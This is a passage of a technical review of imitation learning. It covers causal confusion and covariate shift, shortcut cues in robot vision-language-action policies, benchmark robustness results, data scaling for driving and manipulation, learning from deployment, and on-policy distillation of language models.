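| Runner (HalfCheetah) | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

The second observation raised the reward in five of the six tasks, so extra information doesn't always hurt, even when it allows copying. The humanoid remained far below the expert with or without the remedy, so copying can't have been its main problem. Wen and colleagues also had not yet found a significant improvement with image inputs.

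Error on the demonstrations can be a misleading measure of performance, as the hopping robot shows. With the opponent but without the further penalty, the policy's squared error in predicting the expert was 0.0095, more than ten times the ordinary clone's 0.0009, yet it earned 683 points and the clone earned 293.

### The feedback explanation

Spencer and colleagues dispute that any of this is a causal problem. A confounder is a hidden influence on both the state and the action, but in these experiments the learner observed everything the expert used. So when the demonstrations include a particular combination of brake light and road, they show what the expert would do if an experimenter set up that combination by hand. Behaviour cloning would learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering all combinations and a class of policies that included the expert's.

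On this view, feedback causes the damage. The previous action predicts the next one very well in the demonstrations, so the learner relies on it. Once the learner brakes by mistake, that action becomes part of its next input and makes it more likely to brake again. Causal confusion would then be a severe form of covariate shift.

The two diagnoses lead to different fixes. Spencer and colleagues keep the suspicious variable and correct for the shift. They run the policy in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then give steps from those states in the original demonstrations more weight in training. If the learner spends 10% of its time stopped on a clear road and the expert spent 0.1%, each recorded step of the expert stopped on a clear road counts 100 times.

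Let C be the largest of these ratios, and let u again be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause. Ordinary cloning with an error rate of ε has a shortfall of at most uCεH over H steps. If the weights are accurate, ε can be the weighted error instead, and the bound becomes uεH. This matches DAgger's bound without further questions to the expert. If the learner reaches a state that the expert never entered, C is infinite and there are no recorded steps from that state to reweight.

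They also repeated the test with the previous action, using 25 demonstrations per task. In MountainCar, the cloned policy scored −105.4 with the previous action and −107.8 without it, close to the expert's −99.6. The running robot scored 4,338 with it and 4,388 without. The walker's score dropped from 5,349 to 4,451, but results varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance. They attribute the poor results of cloning in earlier papers to weaker training and unsuitable networks. The two groups used different experts and networks, so the comparison isn't well controlled.

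Spencer and colleagues concede that the causal account is right in one case, when the expert reacts to something the learner can't observe. Even unlimited data won't help in that case.

### Experiments that would separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that the policy will rely on the brake light and drive badly as a result, so bad driving doesn't favour one account over the other. Three experiments would be more informative.

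An experimenter could edit the light in single recorded images and see whether the policy chooses a different action. The policy's actions can't affect recorded images, so any change would measure how much it relies on the light. The additional harm when the same policy drives by itself would then measure the effect of feedback from its own actions.

A second experiment would keep the light in view but have the expert occasionally press the wrong pedal, so that every combination of light and road appears in the recordings. If Spencer and colleagues are right, more such data and a larger network should close the gap. Any remaining gap would suggest that the expert was using information hidden from the learner.

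The third test would replace the light with a cue that matches the expert's actions just as well but that the learner can't affect, such as a poster on the wall. If the policy fails when someone changes the poster before the run, feedback through the poster cannot have caused the failure.

The dispute remains open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) treats causal confusion and covariate shift as names for the same family of failures, and notes that only DAgger, which is resource-intensive, has been shown to work on more than one of them. It also describes a network that can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying one of its inputs. Because copying fits that part exactly, more data of the same kind can't remove the shortcut. This is a counterexample to the view that such shortcuts are always due to a shortage of data.

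### When the camera angle gives away the task

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a real robot arm that is similar to the third experiment. The researchers fine-tuned π0, a *vision-language-action model*, which is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the arm's movements. They used two sets of demonstrations, each pairing one camera position with one object and its instruction. They then gave the model the instruction from one set while using the camera position from the other.

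The policy succeeded in only 20% of these tests, often ignoring the instruction and carrying out the task that belonged to the camera position. The arm's movements don't affect the fixed camera's position, so feedback can't have produced this cue. But the new combination of camera position and instruction was also missing from the training data, as in Spencer and colleagues' explanation. The result is therefore evidence against feedback, but it doesn't show whether the policy misidentified the causes of the expert's actions or the training data covered too few situations.

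When Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third object, recorded from both camera positions, success rose to 75% and the policy stopped performing the wrong task. The added demonstrations only made camera position useless for predicting the task, and included none of the tested combinations. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera position raised success to 55%.

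They think the same thing happens on a large scale in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings that many laboratories made separately. Each laboratory has its own room, cameras and tasks, so the background reveals the likely task. In a simulated scene resembling one laboratory's recordings, three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three tried to pick up a can of cola, a task that occurs only in another laboratory's recordings.

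A formula shows how variety within each set weakens such a cue. Let U be the task and V the camera position, and suppose two equally large sets have no tasks or positions in common. Within each set, the two vary independently. The strength of the link between U and V, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

4/(D + 4),

where D adds up the entropies of task and camera position in both sets, in bits. With one task and one position per set, D is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four positions in each, D is 8 and the link falls to 0.33.

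Adding more camera positions to the demonstrations makes a policy generalise worse if the position depends on the task. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave every task its own position. The policy's success in new combinations of task and position fell to zero.

### Moving objects, cameras and words

LIBERO, the most widely used test of vision-language-action models, gives a simulated arm household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved almost imperceptibly. A policy can therefore score well by memorising where things are.

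Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and the newer π0.5, which all have success rates above 90% on the standard tasks. On one group of tasks, moving the objects cut the success rate to zero for OpenVLA and π0 and to 38% for π0.5. When the objects were moved gradually farther, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 of the simulator's units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4.

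When the researchers moved an object, the gripper still went to where it had been in training. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for it, and when they put a can of soup in its place, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" made almost no difference.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made seven kinds of change and tested ten models. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for six of them. "Arm" means a different starting pose, and "layout" means extra objects or a moved target.

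| Model | No change | Camera | Arm | Rewording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
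| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Moving the camera or the arm lowered success the most overall, since both change how a position in the image relates to a movement of the arm. With a moved camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded much more often when it also had a wrist camera, which moves with the gripper. With the external camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs.

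OpenVLA-OFT scores high on reworded instructions, but this doesn't show that it understands language, because rewording doesn't affect a policy that ignores the instruction. Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, and the model did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero and the arm tended to go for the original object. Detecting that a policy ignores the instruction takes one change that should leave the action the same and another that should alter it.

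Training on more varied scenes helped unevenly. After training on more than 20,000 additional successful runs from altered scenes, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting pose. Part of the gain comes from the added runs covering states that the original demonstrations missed, so that part isn't evidence that the policy learned a rule that extends to new kinds of change.

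### Results from 2026

Newer models do better on these tests, but they differ widely. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran six open models on LIBERO-Plus. Their average success rate was 58.26% under camera changes and 60.35% under changes to the robot. The most robust model lost 11.21 percentage points overall and scored 70.63% in its worst category. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest in the standard, unchanged scenes but only 40.22% under camera changes, so the standard score is a poor guide to robustness.

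*ΔWAM* (2026) reports some of the best results. Its model succeeded in 98.2% of runs with nothing changed, 96.2% with a different starting pose, 94.1% with a new background and 91.2% with reworded instructions. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the objects remain unsolved. The model is a world action model, meaning it predicts how the scene will develop as well as what to do. Boularias similarly advised considering what follows a state, but prediction alone doesn't guarantee robustness, since the two world action models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* differed considerably from each other under changes of camera, background, noise and layout.

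Other designs target a single weakness. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to a local frame that the network predicts from the image, so the same intended movement has a similar description in different scenes. Its success rate was 69.7% under camera changes and 66.0% with a different starting pose. The system in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has a separate planner that interprets the instruction, so a new wording never reaches the part that controls the arm. Rewording did not lower its success rate, which was 88.6%. This system is robust to rewording while still using the instruction, whereas OpenVLA-OFT ignores the instruction on some tasks.

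The failures that *LIBERO-PRO* exposed persist. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy that did well on five standard tasks scored 0% on all of them in the object-swap test, and further training by reinforcement learning did not raise the score. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that its policy typically goes back to the trained task when the instruction asks for another. That policy's weakest categories on LIBERO-Plus were lighting (53.5%) and background (55.6%), both of which most other models handle fairly well.

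On real robots, the choice of distractor matters. Fei and colleagues had found that random extra objects barely affected several models. *Ego Guidance* (2026) instead placed a carrot beside the cucumber that the robot had to move, and extra flowers beside the flower it had to hand over. Average success fell from 90% to 35% for π0.5 and from 85% to 25% for the paper's own model. Random objects may not disturb a policy because they lack the shape or colour it relies on, while a carrot is shaped much like a cucumber.

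### From a lower score to a cue

A drop in success shows that a policy relies on a cue only if nothing but that cue changed. *RoboSnap* (2026) therefore changes one thing at a time in its real-robot tests, moving the object about 10 centimetres, switching off the room light, covering the table with a cloth, or moving the camera or the arm. Even then, success may drop because the policy recognised the situation but lacked the skill to handle it. When *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* replaced a book with a different kind of object, success fell almost to zero, but the new object also needed a different grip. If a gripper closes on the empty spot where a bottle used to stand, that is better evidence that the policy memorised a position.

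A test can also miss a cue that it never alters. LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, so a wrist camera appears to protect a policy against camera movement. *RoboLab* (2026) moved both cameras at random and found that in successful runs the wrist camera was nearly always close to its usual position, while the external camera could be much further from its own. The policies therefore depended on the wrist camera, which LIBERO-Plus leaves in place.

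Single changes don't predict combinations well either. If one change leaves 60% of the original successes and another leaves 80%, independent effects would leave 48%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each pair, and consistently found fewer successes than independent effects would leave. Tests on real robots are much smaller. With the carrot on the table, π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

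None of these tests measures how often a change occurs in use, though that can determine which policy is better. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of runs with the camera in place and 59.7% with it moved, while π0-FAST succeeds in 85.5% and 66.4%. If the camera moves in a fraction p of runs, OpenVLA-OFT's overall rate is 97.1 − 37.4p and π0-FAST's is 85.5 − 19.1p, so π0-FAST is better only if the camera has moved in more than 63% of runs. OpenVLA-OFT would therefore be the better choice in a factory that bolts its cameras down, even though it is less robust to camera movement.

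## Results from cars and robots in the real world

Extra demonstrations can help a policy in two ways. They can cover more states, where the learner then only has to copy the expert. They can also be varied enough for the learner to find a rule that works in states the demonstrations still don't cover. A test in the streets or rooms where the expert worked can't separate these effects, so the most useful studies test in new places and vary the number of training places independently of the number of demonstrations.

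### Sixty days of good driving

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network for the self-driving car company Waymo on about 60 days of continuous expert driving, compared with the few minutes used to train ALVINN. The paper gives the number of examples as 30 million in one passage and 26 million in another. A separate system turned laser and camera data into a map of the surrounding 80 by 80 metres, showing the road, the planned route, the traffic lights and a box for each road user, so the network didn't have to learn to recognise these from raw data. The network used this map to predict the car's path over the next two seconds, and a conventional controller did the steering and braking.

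Plain behaviour cloning still wasn't good enough. When a car was parked on a narrow street, the policy would get stuck behind it or hit it, although there was room to pass. Bansal and colleagues blamed compounding errors.

ChauffeurNet added synthetic examples of a car recovering from mistakes to its training data. To make each one, the researchers took a recorded path, kept its start and end, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the three points, so that the example showed the car returning from a position off the recorded path. Pomerleau had needed to distort camera images for the same purpose, but ChauffeurNet's input was a map, which could be redrawn from the new position. The altered examples were given a tenth of the weight of real ones in training so that the network would not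 learn to swerve.

Some altered paths ran into other cars or off the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these, because their expert had never crashed, and added a penalty for collisions:

(1/n) Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y).

The sum runs over the n squares of the map. B is the predicted probability that the car will occupy a square, and O is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. This penalty soon stops having any effect on real driving examples, because a network that predicts the expert's path well predicts no collisions, but it still has an effect on the altered examples. A similar penalty discourages leaving the road.

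The imitation loss and the penalties can conflict, because the path to imitate in an altered example may include a collision. The final version therefore learned from the penalties alone on a random half of the examples. The table gives results for five versions, each tested in simulation on 20 variations of a situation.

| Version | Hits the parked car | Recovers after starting off course |
|---|---|---|
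| Behaviour cloning | About half | None |
| Adding altered paths | About half | At least half |
| Adding penalties as well | About half | At least half |
| Same, with the imitation loss halved | About half | All |
| Same, with the imitation loss ignored in half the examples | 10% | All |

Recovery depended largely on whether the training data included examples of returning to the lane. The cloned policy had none and never recovered, while every version with such examples recovered at least when the car started slowly. Avoiding a parked car was harder. Bansal and colleagues credit the altered paths and the collision penalty for the final version's success, but two other versions had both and still crashed about half the time. The difference in this test came from training the final version without imitation on some of the examples. The final version did worse behind a slow car, where it twice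 tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. The parked-car test covers only four locations at five starting speeds, so its percentages are rough.

All five versions also trained with the car's own past path hidden in half of the examples. Bansal and colleagues warn that without this, a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. Wen and colleagues later studied this copying problem in simulated robots.

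The cloned policy predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final version did on 10,000 recorded examples, but it drove far worse. The final version also drove one of Waymo's real cars, handling turns and stop signs. Waymo published videos of these drives but no failure rates, and Bansal and colleagues conceded that the network was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

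### Adding a reward for safety

Four years later, another Waymo-led team replaced the invented recoveries with practice in a simulator. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their policy maximises

E[Σ γᵗR(s_t, a_t)] + λ E[log π(a | s)].

The first average is over the policy's own simulated driving, and the second is over the expert's recorded states and actions. The constant λ sets the weight on imitation. The reward R is zero or negative, and penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. In states the expert visited, both terms guide the policy. In other states, the policy depends mainly on the reward and the simulator's dynamics, much as in inverse reinforcement learning, except that people wrote this reward by hand.

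Lu and colleagues compared this with behaviour cloning, with reinforcement learning alone, and with MGAIL, which imitates the expert while practising in the simulator but has no safety reward. They also ranked segments by difficulty, using a classifier that estimates how likely one of Waymo's planners is to have a collision or near miss. The table shows results after training on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

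| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

The paper's headline result is that the combined method had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL on the hardest segments. Across all segments, MGAIL did slightly better, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. The combined policy also drove more slowly than the expert, which alone may have prevented some collisions. In a separate test, a small reward for progress made the car travel farther without much loss of safety.

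The same experiments tested whether better-chosen demonstrations help. A cloned policy trained on all 6.4 million segments failed in 9.74% of the hardest test segments. One trained on 400,000 hard segments failed in 5.79%, so a sixteenth of the data gave 41% fewer failures. Training on only the hardest 40,000 raised the rate to 7.66%, and on ordinary segments this policy did worse than the one trained on everything. Much of the benefit probably came from covering the kinds of segments used in the test, because the same classifier selected the hard segments for both training and testing.

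All these tests took place in simulation, where the other road users repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined policy, 15 were collisions in which the car had left its recorded path and a replayed road user hit it, though a real driver might have braked. *Self-play* would let the traffic react, because copies of the policy control the other cars. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies it to networks that go directly from sensor data to a driving plan.

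### More hours of driving

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA (2025) measured the effect of training data volume. They trained networks on 16 to 8,192 hours of the company's recordings, doubling the amount each time. The networks took images from three cameras as input and predicted the car's path for the next three seconds. The test drives came from different regions than the training drives, so a network couldn't do well by memorising particular junctions.

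According to the summary in *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), performance improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the hours of training data, both in predicting recorded paths and in simulated driving. Each doubling of the data therefore brought roughly the same gain, but the first doubling took 16 extra hours and the last took 4,096. One reason progress was so slow is that most driving is uneventful. Lane changes made up 3% of the recordings, so the smallest training set contained only about half an hour of them and the largest about 250 hours. Once data was plentiful, larger networks gained more from additional data than smaller ones did.

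The study doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. Naumann and colleagues kept the mix of motorways, cities, weather and daylight about the same at every size, so a larger set had both more places and more repetition. They also trained for longer on the larger sets. The network went through the 16-hour set 20 times and the 8,192-hour set twice, so it processed about 51 times as many hours of recordings in total with the larger set. The recordings, simulator and results are all NVIDIA's own.

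Other work on driving suggests that the choice of recordings also matters. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare situations helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. It also cites a 2025 study by Baniodeh and colleagues that found closer agreement between accuracy on recordings and performance in simulated driving. This is encouraging because the two measures had given opposite results for ChauffeurNet, but the agreement may hold only for some kinds of network and data. *DriveVLA-W0* describes the expert's actions as too sparse a training signal, and tries to get more from each recording by also training the network to predict how the scene will develop.

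### Varying places, objects and demonstrations separately

Robot arms allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can choose where to record and how often. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) had people record demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which they could carry between places without moving a robot. One task was to pick up a bottle, pour from it into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. Another was to pick up a computer mouse and place it on a mouse pad, facing forward.

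Lin and colleagues made three sets of recordings for each task: 32 different objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places with a different object in each. They recorded 120 demonstrations per object, place or pair, of which about 110 were usually valid. They then tested each policy with objects or places that were new to it. Testers scored each stage of the task out of three points without knowing which policy they were watching. The table gives the average score as a share of the maximum.

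| Number in training | Pouring, new objects | Pouring, new places | Pouring, both new | Mouse, new objects | Mouse, new places | Mouse, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
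| 32 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Lower rows also have more demonstrations in total, so this table alone doesn't show that variety caused the improvement. Lin and colleagues also trained policies on fractions of the recordings, so we can compare policies trained on about 450 demonstrations from different numbers of places. Each place in this comparison has its own object.

| Places | Demonstrations per place | Pouring | Mouse |
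|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | About 55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | About 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | About 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Spreading the same number of demonstrations over eight times as many places more than doubled the mouse score. With 32 places, raising the number of demonstrations per place from about 28 to 110 improved the scores only from 0.84 to 0.88 for pouring and from 0.87 to 0.92 for the mouse. In another test, with 64 objects over 16 places, the pouring score was 0.78 with 800 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400.

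Spreading a fixed number of demonstrations across too many places can also hurt performance. With about 230 demonstrations in total, collecting seven in each of 32 places gave a pouring score of 0.58, while collecting 28 in each of eight places gave 0.69. Lin and colleagues recommend about 50 demonstrations per place for tasks of this difficulty, with one object in each place. Using several objects per place helped when there were few places but made little difference with 16.

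They fitted a curve to the gap between each score and a perfect 1. For n places, each with its own object, the gap is

- about 1.07 × n^(−0.58) for pouring
- about 1.26 × n^(−0.68) for the mouse.

Each doubling of n therefore removes about a third of the remaining gap. By the second formula, a mouse score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, or about 60,000 demonstrations at 50 each. That is 37 times the largest number of places in the data. The curve was fitted to six points, and at n = 1 it gives a gap of 1.26, although no gap can exceed 1. The prediction also depends on enough variety eventually removing every error, so any mistakes caused by the gripper or camera would make the target unreachable.

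Lin and colleagues then applied their method to two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people recorded all the demonstrations for both tasks in one afternoon. After training on demonstrations from 32 places, the robot succeeded in 85% of attempts at pouring, 92.5% with the mouse, 87.5% with towels and 90% with chargers. Each figure comes from 40 attempts in eight new places with new objects. Success varied between places, and in one the robot poured correctly in only two of five attempts. Eight places are too few to estimate how often a robot would encounter one that difficult.

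The policy's success depended on the network's earlier training as well as the demonstrations. The best policy scored 0.90 and used DINOv2, an image network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of pictures, with the whole network trained further on the pouring task. An identical network without that earlier training scored 0.03 when trained on the same demonstrations. Freezing the DINOv2 features gave 0.00, and a smaller version of DINOv2 gave 0.66. So the number of places a robot needs demonstrations from depends on what its network has already learned about which images are alike, and the fitted curves apply only to this combination of network and task.

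Aliasing also occurred in the pouring task. When the bottle was close to the mug, the policy had trouble telling whether it was about to pour or had just finished, because the two moments look the same. Demonstrations from more places would not have helped. Lin and colleagues solved this by also giving the network an image from a quarter of a second earlier. A later paper, *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025), proposes using separate curves for different kinds of variation to decide which demonstrations to collect next.

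### Homes absent from training

Lin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task. Physical Intelligence aimed for a broader policy with π0.5, the vision-language-action model that did comparatively well in the altered LIBERO scenes. In *$\pi_{0.5}$*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe how the model controls a wheeled robot with two arms. Its training data included about 400 hours of recordings of such robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including fixed robot arms in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and captioned images from the web.

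To measure the effect of variety, Black and colleagues trained versions on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They set the length of training so that every version saw the same number of different examples. They then tested the robot in mock kitchens and bedrooms on putting dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and on making a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. Variety is the likely cause, because the quantity of data was equal.

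Another version, trained on recordings from the test rooms themselves, did only about as well as the version with 104 other locations. When Black and colleagues trained on the test rooms without the other robots' data or the web images, performance was much worse. Demonstrations from a place were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance there. Even a familiar kitchen presents new states, because the dishes lie in different positions and the robot approaches them differently each time.

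However, the count of 104 locations understates the variety of the training data. Every version in the comparison had first trained on data from other robots, including fixed arms in many homes, so even the version with three locations had trained on data from many kitchens, though not from a wheeled robot. Performance fell significantly when Black and colleagues removed the data from either the fixed arms in homes or the laboratory robots. Removing the web images made no significant difference on the four household tasks, but it did when the robot had to pick out kinds of object absent from its robot data, such as a funnel or safety goggles.

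Black and colleagues also tested the robot in three real homes, where it performed about as well as in the mock rooms. The developer ran these tests itself, with ten attempts per task. The scores measure progress rather than completion, so putting half the dishes in the sink scores about 50%. The homes were new to the robot, but its training data included all of the tasks. Unfamiliar drawer handles still caused failures, and the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly. Its arm could also block its view of a spill, which is another case where the current image lacks information the robot needs to choose the right action.

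π0.5's failures in the LIBERO-PRO tests show that good results in new homes don't guarantee that it ignores misleading cues elsewhere. A model can succeed in the standard LIBERO tasks by remembering positions, but a model trained in many homes can't rely on this because the sink is in a different place in each one.

### Corrections and the robot's own attempts

Recording in more homes still leaves out the states that a robot's own mistakes produce. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence added data from these states. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe a method called RECAP, which combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by a human operator. After general training, it works as follows:

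1. Train the policy on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
2. Let the robot attempt the task, and record whether each attempt succeeds. In some attempts, an operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong.
3. Train a second network on all the data to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail.
4. Use these predictions to label each action as good or bad.
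5. Train the policy on all the data, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works by itself, this input is always set to good.

The labels come from the *advantage* of an action, which measures how much more progress the robot made towards finishing than expected. Suppose the second network predicts 600 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 500. The robot has made 100 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is 50. If it instead drops the cup and the prediction rises to 620, the advantage is −70. An action counts as good if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task. The operator's corrections always count as good.

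Unlike the expert in DAgger, the operator takes the controls, and only when intervening seems necessary. Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone would be enough, despite the theory behind DAgger. Taking over disrupts the task, operators do it inconsistently, and a correction can prevent a disaster but can't teach the robot to work a little faster. The robot can learn such small improvements from its own attempts, because the second network can compare quick attempts with slow ones.

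On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and cut the failure rate by at least half. Successes per hour depend on both reliability and speed. If failures fell from 20% to 10%, for example, each attempt would be only 12.5% more likely to succeed, and most of the doubling would have to come from faster work. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes for use in a factory. The developer reported all these results and did not compare the long runs with any other policy.

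Amin and colleagues trained policies with two other reinforcement-learning methods on the same data from the robot, and RECAP did significantly better, so its advantage over those methods can't come from the additional data alone. The comparison with a policy trained only on demonstrations is less informative, because RECAP also had recordings of the states that the robot reaches by itself. The improvement could come from covering those states, from the labels, or from both.

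Comparing successive models is harder still. π*0.6 uses a newer and larger language model than π0.5 and was trained on data from more robots. Its network for producing movements has 860 million parameters instead of 300 million. If π*0.6 folds laundry better than π0.5, that doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from learning from experience. Cars present the same problem, because a company may change its sensors, maps and safety checks along with its policy.

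By November 2026, learning from deployment had become a recognised stage of training. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from deployment among the ways to improve a model after its general training. It also describes how training data have grown from tens of thousands of recorded episodes to tens of thousands of hours from many kinds of robot, plus human video, simulation and the robots' own attempts.

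A robot can only learn from its own successes if it sometimes succeeds. A policy that completes a new task in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, but at 0.01% the chance is 1%. This may be why reinforcement learning did not help in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, where the policy's success rate started at 0% after the objects were swapped. Human corrections can provide the missing successes, but the operator then has to demonstrate what to do in the new states.

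## Language models trained on demonstrations

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far, including the prompt, and whose action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers. This is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. A model that gives every token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.99 will reproduce the full answer about once in 23,000 tries. A model writing long answers will therefore nearly always depart from the demonstrated text at some point, though most departures may be harmless.

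When the model only writes text, the dynamics are trivial, because the next state is the old text plus the chosen token. Knowing the dynamics helps less here than it did on the racetrack. A car that drifts off a recorded path can steer back to it, but text only gets longer, so a model that has written a token the expert didn't write can't return to a demonstrated state. At best, it can reach a similar state by writing something like "that step was wrong". When the model uses tools, the dynamics are no longer trivial, because a search result or a program's output adds text that the model didn't choose and often couldn't have predicted.

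A bigger difference from the car is that the model is pretrained. Before fine-tuning, it has learned to predict the next token across a vast body of text, so it already assigns a probability to every action in every state. In states the demonstrations missed, it therefore tends to do whatever pretraining made likely, whereas Rajaraman and colleagues' learner acts arbitrarily.

Pretraining makes it harder to measure how a language model generalises from demonstrations. Boularias could count the states of the racetrack and identify those missing from the demonstrations. Nobody can list the states that pretraining covered, so a state missing from the demonstrations may still be familiar to the model. Researchers can, however, train copies of one pretrained model on different demonstrations. Any consistent difference between the copies then comes from the demonstrations, even if nobody knows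 how much of each copy's behaviour comes from pretraining.

### A teacher that grades the student's own text

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Ordinarily, the student learns from text the teacher generated, so its training doesn't cover the states that only its own mistakes lead to. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

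Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, treated distillation as imitation learning with an expert who is available to answer questions. Their *on-policy distillation* works as follows:

1. Give the student a prompt and let it write an answer.
2. Run the teacher over the same text, and record the probabilities it gives to the next token at each position.
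3. Adjust the student so that its own probabilities at those positions move towards the teacher's.
4. Repeat with new answers from the updated student.

In on-policy distillation, as in DAgger, the learner's own actions determine which states the expert labels. But the teacher gives a probability for each possible next token instead of a single action. It can also score a whole answer in one pass, whereas the human expert in DAgger's driving experiment had to give a steering command for every image. DAgger keeps all its earlier examples, while the student in on-policy distillation can train on newly generated text each time.

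Thinking Machines Lab measures the disagreement by the *reverse KL divergence*, which is the average over the student's own tokens of

log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token).

If the student assigned a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigned it 0.05, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If the teacher assigned it 0.6 instead, the student receives a reward of 0.18. Reinforcement learning would usually score the same answer with a single number, which doesn't show where a mistake occurred.

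Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 to 800 million, which are very small by current standards. Averaged over the students, on-policy distillation improved summaries of news articles 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods. The ratio was 1.7 for translation and 1.9 for school arithmetic. The smallest student did better with on-policy distillation on 5% of the news articles, without human summaries, than with ordinary distillation on the full set with summaries. These tests used the same kinds of task as the training. When the researchers trained a student on general instructions and tested it on two collections of tasks it hadn't trained on, the gains were only 2 percentage points on one and 1 on the other.

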